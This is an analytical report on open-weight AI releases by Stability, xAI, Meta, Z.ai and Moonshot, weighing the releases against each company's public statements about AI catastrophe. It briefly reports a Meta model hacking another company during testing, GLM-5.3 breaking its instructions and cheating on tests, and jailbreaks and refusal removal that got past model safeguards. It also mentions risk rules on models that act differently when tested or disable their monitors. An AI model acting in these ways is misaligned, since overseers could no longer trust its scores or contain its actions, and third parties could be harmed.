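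The safety documentation listed forbidden uses, warned that the training data contained sexual material, and described the model's social biases. Stability also supplied a filter to block explicit pictures, but users could switch it off by changing the code. For the second version, in November 2022, the company removed explicit images from the training data. This was an early use of data filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues later tried on biology. Stability did not test for biological or cyber weapons, but such tests would have made no sense for an image model.

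Mostaque signed the pause letter seven months after the release, and he signed the extinction statement in May 2023. Between the two, Stability published StableLM, a family of open language models. The first versions had 3 billion and 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than GPT-4, so the pause he had asked for would not have covered them either.

#### Openness as protection against concentrated power

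Mostaque's main argument for openness was about who should control AI. In October 2022 he said he trusted people and the community more than a central, unelected body in control of the most powerful technology in the world. In May 2023, the month he signed the extinction statement, Stability told a US Senate subcommittee that open models would improve safety through transparency and encourage competition.

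If only a few companies hold the best systems, they could abuse their power or make a disastrous mistake that no outsider can notice. When a developer publishes its weights, universities, small companies and foreign governments can inspect and adapt the model, and nobody can take away their access later. On this view, the release removes one possible cause of catastrophe, but it may create a worse one by also helping criminals.

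The argument has a gap, because open weights spread the use of AI more than they spread control over its direction. Having a copy of a model does not give someone the means to build the next one. xAI used about 200,000 chips to train Grok 3, according to TechBriefly. If xAI published Grok 3, a university could study and adapt it but could not train its successor. The companies with the most chips would stay ahead, and everyone else would depend on them to keep publishing weights.

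As with gpt-oss, the argument that no one company should control AI gives little support to releasing a weak model while keeping a strong one closed. Musk and Altman have both warned about such control, and both have kept their best models closed. Of these cases, only Stability's first release is fully consistent with the argument.

Mostaque made the argument before he signed either statement, so he did not invent it to excuse a contradiction. But openness also benefited Stability financially. It was a small company without a famous product when it gave Stable Diffusion away, and two months later it raised about $100 million from investors. When money became short, it began charging businesses for commercial use of its newer models in December 2023, while still publishing the weights. Mostaque resigned in March 2024, saying that he would work on decentralised AI and that more centralised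 AI would not beat centralised AI. He kept making the argument after he stopped running the company that profited from it, which makes it more likely that he believed it.

### How far behind, and how well tested

The distance between a released model and the frontier differs widely among the three developers.

| Release | Date | Better model the developer kept closed | Compared with other open models |
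|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | None | Well ahead |
| Grok-1 | March 2024 | Grok-1.5, announced 11 days later | Roughly level with the best |
| Grok 2.5 | August 2025 | Grok 4 | Behind several Chinese models |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Near the top |

Musk became more cautious about what he published as his own company caught up with its competitors. Grok-1 was nearly xAI's best model when its weights were released, but xAI was then behind and had little to lose. By August 2026 SpaceX, which had taken over the Grok models, had released Grok 4.6, which scored about the same as one of OpenAI's leading models, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). The newest Grok model with open weights was by then two years old. Musk may have let this gap widen because he feared powerful open models, or because he finally had a model worth selling.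 Google's motives are just as unclear. Keeping Gemma small makes it convenient to run on cheap hardware, but also keeps it from competing with Gemini.

Google published the most about dangerous abilities, at least for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. xAI published much less for its two releases. Its announcement of Grok-1 described the model's design but gave few details of the training data, and the August 2025 policy contains no results for Grok 2.5.

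xAI may have tested more than it published. The company reserves the right to withhold results to protect public safety, national security or its own trade secrets, and detailed findings about biological weapons could help an attacker. In August 2025 it also cited outside assessments that its current models were worse at realistic hacking than a human professional. If that was true of xAI's models at the time, it was probably true of the older Grok 2.5, even if nobody tested that model separately. The same reasoning is weaker for biology, where xAI relied on filters that a downloaded model does not have.

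Secret tests may make a release safer, but they don't help outsiders judge whether a leader's warnings are sincere, because a company that tested carefully in secret would publish the same thing as one that didn't bother to test. Thin documentation is also weak evidence that a developer doubts its own warnings when the model is old and better ones are freely available, since even a worried developer might see little point in testing it thoroughly. Thin documentation of a model near the frontier would be much stronger evidence.

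In 2025 xAI relied on refusals alone to prevent cyberattacks, because its models were not good enough at hacking to need more. In its June 2026 policy, the company says that frontier models used as agents can already give attackers meaningful help with finding targets, writing exploit code and planning operations. If Musk keeps publishing the weights of each Grok model a year or two after its launch, he will eventually publish one that can give attackers this help, and xAI's policy sets no threshold for withholding weights.

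## Meta: open releases under leaders who dismissed the risk

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, ridiculed warnings of AI catastrophe while the company published some of the strongest open models available. Meta therefore gives some idea of what a company does with its weights when its leaders don't expect such a catastrophe. Its conduct changed once it began trying to earn money from its models, which helps show how much its leaders' beliefs had influenced its releases.

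### What Zuckerberg and LeCun said about the danger

In July 2017 a viewer of one of Zuckerberg's live Facebook videos asked him about Musk's warnings. Zuckerberg replied that he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called doing so "pretty irresponsible". Musk answered that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

LeCun was blunter and gave more of an argument. In June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He thought people who expected a takeover were projecting human nature onto machines. He compared asking how to make superhuman AI safe to asking someone in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe. Nobody had built superhuman AI yet, he argued, and people would not build it if it turned out to be unsafe. In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal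 that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S."

LeCun's confidence came partly from his doubt that large language models would ever lead to human-level intelligence. Fortune (2025) reported his scepticism about the industry's focus on them. Someone who holds this view has little reason to fear that publishing a language model brings a takeover closer. But the view does not address the risk of misuse, since a model can provide detailed information about viruses without being capable of a takeover.

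At a closed Senate meeting in September 2023, the technology critic Tristan Harris said that his organisation had spent $800 removing Llama 2's refusals, and that the model had then explained how to make a biological weapon. Zuckerberg did not deny that people could misuse open models, but replied that they could already find such instructions online. This is a marginal-risk argument, which counts only the risk a model adds to what the internet already makes possible.

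In October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would shut down open AI research. He wrote that if the campaign succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, an outcome he considered a catastrophe.

### From LLaMA to Llama 4

Meta released its first major language model, LLaMA, in February 2023, but only to researchers who applied for the weights and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who were worried about fraud, malware and harassment, wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks before the release.

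Anyone could now get LLaMA, though Meta had not planned this. That July, Meta released its next model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, including businesses. A company that feared misuse might have tightened access instead.

| Release | Date | Largest open version | Compared with the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 65 billion parameters | Better than GPT-3, well behind GPT-4, which came out weeks later |
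| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 70 billion | Near GPT-3.5 on some tests, well behind GPT-4 |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405 billion | About level with GPT-4o on many of Meta's own tests |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 400 billion | Behind the leaders |

Llama 3.1 came closest to the frontier. It was Meta's best language model when it was released, whereas Google, xAI and OpenAI each already had a better model, or were about to launch one, when they released Gemma 4, Grok 2.5 and gpt-oss.

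Fortune (2025) called Llama 4 a flop and described complaints about a rushed release, possibly inflated scores, and signs that Meta was falling behind open rivals such as DeepSeek. Meta had previewed a much larger version, Behemoth, as its most powerful model yet, but still had not released it two months later.

Meta did delay one Llama model over safety testing. It said it had not had time to do enough red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, on the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The larger 70-billion version had passed, so Meta is very unlikely to have thought the smaller one was a threat to humanity. This was ordinary product testing, which a company can do without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

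### Zuckerberg's case for open models

Zuckerberg published his fullest defence of the Llama releases, a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, on 23 July 2024, the day Llama 3.1 came out. He argued that open models would be safer than closed ones, that they would free Meta and other developers from dependence on rivals, and that Meta could afford to give them away.

His safety argument treats accidents and deliberate misuse separately. Accidents include bad medical advice and, in what he called more futuristic scenarios, a model that copies itself or pursues a goal to humanity's detriment. He thought openness helped with accidents because many people could inspect the model and find its faults, as they do with open-source software. But nobody can read a model's billions of weights the way programmers read code line by line.

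Zuckerberg wrote that the risk of deliberate misuse should be judged against what people can quickly find through a search engine. He accepted that individuals might one day use AI to invent new kinds of harm. Large institutions would then have to keep them in check, he wrote, and could do so because they would have similar models and far more computing power. He also thought that closing models would not keep them from China, because its spies could steal weights that fit on a thumb drive.

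TIME reported that many AI safety researchers disagreed. They pointed to deepfakes as a harm that open models had already caused, and warned of worse harms to come.

The letter also gave commercial reasons for releasing Llama openly. Zuckerberg complained that Apple had taxed Meta's apps and blocked features Meta wanted to offer, and he did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. If enough outsiders used Llama, they would build tools for it and chipmakers would make it run faster, which would help Meta. He expected competition to be so close that Meta would lose little of its advantage by giving away any one model. Other developers would also gain, because they could adapt a model to their needs, keep their data private and avoid being tied to one supplier.

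Finally, he said that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a free Llama did not undercut its revenue the way a free GPT-4 would have undercut OpenAI's.

This last reason would favour release almost whatever Meta's leaders believed. Suppose, to use invented figures, that publishing a model brings a company $1 billion worth of free improvements and goodwill, but that OpenAI would lose $5 billion in sales by doing it and Meta would lose nothing. OpenAI would keep the model closed even if its leaders thought it was harmless. Meta would publish it unless its leaders valued the expected harm at more than $1 billion. Meta's leaders could therefore choose to publish if they were sceptics like LeCun, or if they were fairly worried but thought this particular model was unlikely to hurt anyone.

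Free models could also hurt companies that charged for theirs. TIME noted that Meta's strategy had put its competitors under financial pressure. According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), skeptics thought Meta had released its models openly because it was late to AI and wanted to open up the field. In 2022, Altman had hoped that an open model would similarly hurt OpenAI's rivals.

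### Misuse tests at a sceptical company

Meta's tests of Llama 3 for dangerous uses went further in one respect than OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss a year later. The Llama 3 paper, published in July 2024, reports experiments measuring how much the model helped people, whereas OpenAI mostly measured what its model could do alone.

In the hacking experiment, 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems, first tried a challenge with only the internet. They then tried a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model.

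To test whether Llama 3 could help people carry out chemical or biological attacks, Meta gave teams of two six hours to plan a fictitious one, from obtaining the agent to delivering it. The teams had either no relevant training or a moderate amount. Some could use only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of scientific papers and tools for running code. Experts scored the plans and found no significant benefit from the model. Meta concluded that releasing the model carried a low risk of adding to such attacks.

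These experiments are more realistic than multiple-choice questions, but writing a plan is much easier than making a weapon, and a determined group might spend months rather than six hours. Meta also did not report fine-tuning the model for harm before testing it, which OpenAI did report for gpt-oss.

In May 2024 Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which developers promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Meta (2025) published its plan, the *Frontier AI Framework*, the following February. It covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons. A model is rated High if it gives significant help towards a scenario that could end in catastrophe, and Critical if it would "uniquely enable" such a scenario. Meta would not release a High model unless it could reduce the risk, and would stop developing a Critical model if it could not reduce the risk. Meta said in the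 framework that it expected further open releases, so these rules applied to Llama.

The rules had a large loophole because Meta defined "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario would not happen without this particular model. If DeepSeek had already published a model that could break into a well-protected company by itself, a Llama model with the same ability could not have been rated Critical. Meta's definition of High left similar room, because its experiments could compare people using the new model with people using existing AI models. Both levels therefore measured marginal risk. Meta also set no numerical pass marks, saying the science was too immature, and left the decision to senior staff.

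The framework also left out loss of control, which many signatories of the extinction statement feared most. Meta wanted to avoid spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks" that its technology might not plausibly present, and LeCun would have said the same. Meta's leaders thought an AI takeover was fanciful, and the company ignored it while preparing for the misuse they accepted was possible.

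Meta's tests make OpenAI's somewhat weaker evidence that its fear is sincere. Meta ran experiments on weapons planning even though its leaders dismissed the risk of extinction, so a company can have other reasons to test. It may worry about ordinary misuse, lawsuits or criticism from senators, or its safety staff may simply be conscientious. The fact that OpenAI tested at all is therefore only slight evidence of fear, though its malicious fine-tuning still counts for something because it went beyond what Meta reported.

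### Closing and partly reopening, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter Zuckerberg published on 30 July, says that superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source". He still wanted to share the benefits as widely as possible, but he was more cautious about open source than a year earlier, when he had presented openness as the safer course.

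Zuckerberg had already left himself the option of withholding models in 2024, when he said on a podcast that a big change in what they could do might make it irresponsible to publish them (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*).

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to found a start-up that would build AI able to learn how the physical world works. His departure removed the company's most famous sceptic, but it can't have caused the change of policy, which Zuckerberg had announced nearly four months earlier. LeCun was also a research scientist, and Zuckerberg had the final say over releases.

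Meta launched its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept the weights private. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, called the move a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

| 2026 | Model | Weights at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed |
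| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Open |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed, with no decision announced on opening them |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, a version of 1.2 with 816 billion parameters | Open |

Zuckerberg announced the return to open models on 10 August in Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He no longer dismissed the danger, listing hacking and bioterrorism among Meta's concerns and discussing the possibility that AI might gain enough power to put humanity "in peril". He argued for spreading the technology, because if everyone has a superintelligent agent, people and their agents will keep one another in check, as competing businesses do. The most dangerous course, he argued, would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said that he was more worried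 about centralisation than about "any of the specific risks others are talking about".

He also questioned whether his rivals meant what they said. He wrote that he did not understand why anyone who believed AI would eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future".

Platformer objected that Zuckerberg was redefining AI safety as a question of who has power, when the more pressing question was whether anyone could control the systems. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Fortune (2026), called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and wanted governments to pause advanced AI development.

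Zuckerberg's argument works best for contests between people with similar tools. He imagines a court in which everyone has a superintelligent lawyer, so nobody has an unfair advantage. Biology is different because, as Amodei argues, a defence can take years. Zuckerberg admits there are few precedents for judging this risk and proposes that Meta adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. That could work for a closed model, but not for one whose weights are already public.

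Open weights also play little part in the essay's response to the scenario Zuckerberg seems to take most seriously, in which an AI improves itself until it commands more effective computing power than everyone else combined. To prevent this, he wants Meta, other frontier labs and cloud companies to build so much computing capacity that most of it can serve ordinary people's goals. That protection depends on how a few very large companies use their data centres.

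#### Muse Spark Open and the new rules

Meta designed Muse Spark Open for programming and for long tasks that the model carries out by itself. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as the first model in its class that could run on a desktop, using two linked Apple Mac Studio computers.

By then Meta had replaced its 2025 framework. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, which Meta posted the day Muse Spark launched, introduced new rules that cover both open and closed releases. The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, changed the instruction for a High model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical difference is small, even though the change sounds like a retreat, because both versions allow a release once Meta has reduced the risk to Moderate.

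Other changes made the rules stricter. Meta added loss of control to the risks it covers, including models that behave well only when they detect a test, or that disable the systems monitoring them. It also changed the baseline for deciding whether a catastrophe would be new. In the 2025 version, the baseline was what people could do with existing tools. In the 2026 version, it is what they could do without general-purpose AI. This moves the framework from marginal towards absolute risk and closes part of the old loophole, since a danger can now count as new even if another developer's model already poses it.

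Lowering an open model's risk to Moderate requires more than refusals, because attackers can train those away. Meta said that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release and had received extra safety training because its weights would be public. It published detailed results in a model card but released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon".

Zuckerberg also gave Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them. The board could use this to restrain a careless executive, but it has less power over Zuckerberg because he controls enough votes to replace directors who disagree with him.

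### Fear, capability or money

Zuckerberg's own explanation in July 2025 was that superintelligence would bring new dangers. Some of Meta's later conduct fits this, especially the addition of loss of control to its framework. But if Meta had kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 out of fear, it should have become more cautious as its models improved. Instead, in October it published a model that was almost certainly stronger. CNN had reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, which should also have made Meta more careful about releasing weights if fear was the reason.

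A related explanation, that Meta's models had become capable enough to warrant caution, doesn't fit the timing. Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that a big enough jump in ability might change his mind, but he announced the new caution three months after Llama 4 disappointed people, when Meta's problem was that its models were too weak. Even in July 2026, Big Technology reported that Meta had struggled to build a frontier model and was renting models from competitors. A fixed limit on dangerous capability also can't explain why Meta closed the weaker Muse Spark and later opened a stronger version.

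The marginal-risk argument could still support this explanation, because other open models had improved between April and October. Meta claimed only that Muse Spark Open was the most capable *American* open-weight model. But Meta did not give marginal risk as its reason for changing course.

A new business model explains the closure better. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Llama had given Meta influence while rivals earned more by selling access to their models. As early as July 2025, Lin and Wu reported speculation that Meta would turn to proprietary models to get a return on the researchers it was hiring at great expense. Griffin and Wagner (2026) describe this shift, towards models that Meta could keep to itself and charge for, in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*. Muse Spark came with a private trial of paid access for developers. Zuckerberg had pointed out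 in 2024 that Meta did not sell its models. That was one of the main reasons for giving them away, and it was ceasing to be true.

The same explanation can also account for Meta's return to open weights in August, though less neatly. Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a personal computer, and Muse Spark Open appeared six weeks after Meta had launched version 1.3 as a closed product. Meta released the smaller model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The larger one's licence has commercial restrictions but lets many developers use it for free. Google and xAI had similarly published useful models without giving away their best products.

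Open models could also serve Meta's commercial and political goals. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, interpreted the release as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware that other companies control. Zuckerberg was also lobbying Washington not to restrict open models and to loosen the rules on training data. He defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (ABC News, 2026) noted that the Trump administration was promising to crack down on Chinese companies that distilled American models. A company lobbying for such policies looks more convincing if it has just released an open model itself.

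Meta had less to gain from open releases in Europe. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but that these exemptions don't cover frontier models. Meta would not say whether it planned to release Muse Spark 1.3 openly.

Zuckerberg may still believe that openness protects people from concentrated power. He was making that argument in 2024, and it fits the October release. But Meta stopped publishing its main models when it had something to sell, which is evidence that this belief was not the main motive. Zuckerberg's essay also does not explain why Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights from the public in April.

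### Meta's consistency and OpenAI's inconsistency

On the surface, Meta's releases seem more consistent with its leaders' stated beliefs than OpenAI's do. Meta's leaders dismissed the danger and published their best model, and the company became more cautious about releasing weights when Zuckerberg began to talk about new risks. OpenAI published gpt-oss even though Altman had warned of extinction.

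But Meta's words and actions could match without the beliefs causing the actions. In 2024 the company had good commercial reasons to publish Llama, and a leader sceptical of the risk had no reason to stop it. In 2025 it had good commercial reasons to close its models, and talk of safety made the change easier to defend. Business strategy may even have shaped the stated beliefs, since the person who writes Meta's essays about AI also decides its strategy and can choose arguments that suit it. LeCun's scepticism is harder to explain this way, because he based it on technical views that put him at odds with Meta's investment in language models.

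In 2024 Meta's leaders were sceptical of catastrophic risk and the company had almost no model revenue to lose, while OpenAI's leaders warned of catastrophe and their company depended on that revenue. Either difference could explain why Meta gave away its best model and OpenAI did not. Meta's later history helps to separate the two explanations. Zuckerberg went on saying that centralisation worried him more than any specific danger, but Meta started charging for its models. Its releases then came to look much more like OpenAI's, with the newest model for sale and a smaller or slightly older one for anyone to download.

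## Chinese developers that signed safety commitments and published weights

By the time Meta returned to open weights in the autumn of 2026, the strongest open models came from China. Most Chinese developers have said little in public about AI catastrophes. The clearest exceptions are Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Both publish weights and have made written promises about severe risks from AI.

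### What the two developers promised

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signers of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Meta, Google, OpenAI and xAI also signed. Each company promised to assess its frontier models before deploying them and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below its threshold.

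The promise should cover Z.ai's releases, because publishing a model is one way of deploying it. But the commitments contain no separate rule for open weights, and they mention weights only in a provision on protecting unreleased ones from theft. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and Z.ai does not seem to have published any, so outsiders can't tell whether a given model breaks the promise. The commitments are milder than the statement Altman signed, because they refer to severe risks without mentioning extinction.

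In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published a more detailed risk framework, written with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. It covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, and several ways of losing control of AI, such as models that deceive their developers or copy themselves. Models in a "green zone" can go into ordinary use. Models that cross a yellow line, an early warning, need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

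The laboratory tested recent frontier models against these lines and found that none had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow line for hacking either, but the researchers could not rule out that models had crossed it in biology and chemistry. That same month, the laboratory published the weights of Intern-S1, a 241-billion-parameter model it had trained heavily on scientific material, including chemistry. A developer can't control how people deploy a model that anyone can download, so even a possible yellow rating is a reason for caution about releasing weights. The laboratory did not break a clear promise, though, since it had not concluded that Intern-S1 was dangerous.

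### Z.ai's launch of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, published two months earlier, with further training on longer and more varied tasks. CAISI had noted that Z.ai published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2, but such scores were a large part of the GLM-5.3 launch. Z.ai compared the model with Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that lacks its cybersecurity safeguards and that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations.

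| Z.ai's tests | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws in software | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-building tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 |

By Z.ai's own figures, then, GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them.

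Z.ai acknowledged that these skills pose "clear dual-use risks", meaning that they can help both attackers and defenders (Knight, 2026, *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here*). The company kept the weights private for about two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before.

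The delay is some evidence of concern, but Z.ai announced an approximate release date for the weights before it had finished the assessments. This suggests that it had already decided to release the model and was using the time to improve it. By contrast, OpenAI gave no new date when it postponed gpt-oss for safety tests in July 2025.

Z.ai described three layers of protection. One system blocks abusive requests before they reach the model, a second checks the user's intent while the model is working, and the model itself is trained to refuse dangerous tasks. The Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报 reported in *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强* that Z.ai said only the third layer would still work once the weights were public. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, which it can enforce only on its own service.

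Z.ai does not seem to have published the results of its two weeks of assessment, or any test in which it fine-tuned GLM-5.3 for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It did publish a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source software projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The list shows that the model can help defenders, but it is not a safety test.

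### Anthropic's report

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examined how well the model could build attacks and how easily users could get past its refusals.

Anthropic's researchers compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to trusted defenders in April because of its hacking ability. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. GLM-5.3's success rate of 12 per cent was far below the 54.4 per cent that Z.ai reported, probably because ExploitBench also records progress towards an attack, while Anthropic counted only finished attacks. The researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find unknown flaws in a browser and carried out a full attack on it in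 an isolated environment, Securities Times (证券时报) reported.

In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they acknowledged that defenders could use the model too.

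The comparison of safeguards is less informative than it looks, because a closed model like Claude can have protections around it that no downloaded model can match. A skilled attacker could also have trained away stronger refusals. GLM-5.3's weak refusals mattered mainly because they let people who could not do such training misuse the model.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells access to closed models and Z.ai gives away a rival. The earlier GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as comparable American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). A report that open models are dangerous and Claude is well protected is good advertising for Claude. But Z.ai, which has the opposite interest, made similar claims about the later model's hacking ability when launching it. The companies mainly disagree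 about whether the public should have the model.

Z.ai does not seem to have replied publicly to the report. At the launch, it had said that the world "must also have an open shield" and argued that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software need strong tools as much as the customers of a few closed developers do.

### Independent tests

Testers with less at stake than Anthropic largely confirmed the model's abilities. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 twelve days before Anthropic did and found it was the best open-weight model at hacking. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, but testers elsewhere reached similar conclusions. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

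The most concrete evidence comes from *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI. It examines the period between Mozilla publishing a fix for its Firefox browser and the fix reaching users. GLM-5.3 worked out the underlying flaws from the published fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. With about $1,000 of computing, it produced an attack that could read a visitor's files as soon as a web page loaded.

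The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete multi-stage attacks, but in separate tests the model broke its instructions and cheated to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Some of its test scores may therefore overstate its skill. Cheating can't explain the Firefox results, though, because those attacks worked.

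*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. Anyone with enough money and skill could have tried this in June, starting from the same public weights. GLM-5.2's scores at release therefore understated the danger of publishing it, the problem that OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning was meant to address.

It is less clear whether this ability has caused much harm. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, more than a month after its release. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and victims often don't know which tools an attacker used. Hackers were certainly experimenting with AI. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) noted that in the week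 Z.ai announced the model, researchers at the company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

### Kimi K3, a release without a warning

Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, a month before GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and comes close to the leading closed models in general ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are practically tied on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3's launch set off a dispute in Washington over whether to restrict open models.

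Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench when CAISI tested it, higher than GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open model at hacking in June. This score isn't directly comparable with Z.ai's 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, because the two organisations ran the test separately.

Moonshot did not sign the Seoul commitments, and its leaders are not known to have publicly warned of catastrophe. Its release therefore can't show that they were insincere about the risk. Moonshot is closer to Meta in 2024, whose leaders did not expect a catastrophe and published the weights of their best model.

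Z.ai and another Chinese company published models of similar general ability about a month apart, but only Z.ai had promised to withhold a model that was too dangerous. The visible differences in Z.ai's conduct were a delay of about two weeks, some safeguards that mostly stopped working on release, and a public acknowledgement of the risk.

### How far open models trail closed ones

| Comparison | Estimated gap in hacking ability |
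|---|---|
| UK AISI, on GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, on GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview | Less than 5 months |

The last figure is the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai's publication of the GLM-5.3 weights in August. It depends on a single test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that combines several tests and is probably a better guide to overall hacking ability.

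Even the largest of these estimates is much shorter than the one-year gap Hassabis suggested between the frontier and an open release. Anthropic used its months of lead to let defenders search important software for flaws, and they found more than 10,000. But flaws still have to be repaired after they are found, and the Firefox experiments show that even a published repair can help attackers until users install it.

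### Why GLM-5.3 is harder to explain than gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss after testing suggested that nobody could fine-tune it to the High level on OpenAI's risk scale. GLM-5.3 would probably have counted as High in cybersecurity, the rating OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution in February 2026. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released that same month, and GLM-5.3 is considerably better than GLM-5.2. Z.ai never adopted OpenAI's scale, but it had promised to set its own. The idea that a developer fears only stronger models explains the gpt-oss release fairly well, but it is much less convincing when the developer itself advertises a model as nearly equal to one its competitor withholds.

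The argument that releasing GLM-5.3 added little risk also fails, at least for hacking. Kimi K3 was already available, but CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking, and Epoch's index gives the same result. Z.ai had deliberately trained it on longer and harder tasks, and its hacking ability was one result. A company that considered this ability a grave danger could have published a version without that training.

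Z.ai had strong business reasons to release it anyway. Its shares rose more than 2,000 per cent between its listing in January and late June, as GLM-5.2 won attention abroad, KrASIA reported. Its founder wanted an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable by the end of 2026, according to Axios. Publishing weights also helps a Chinese company reach foreign customers who would not send it their data. A month after the launch, Z.ai said that cybersecurity had become the first specialised field in which GLM-5.3 earned substantial revenue, and that 100 organisations were using its models in security work, 证券时报 reported.

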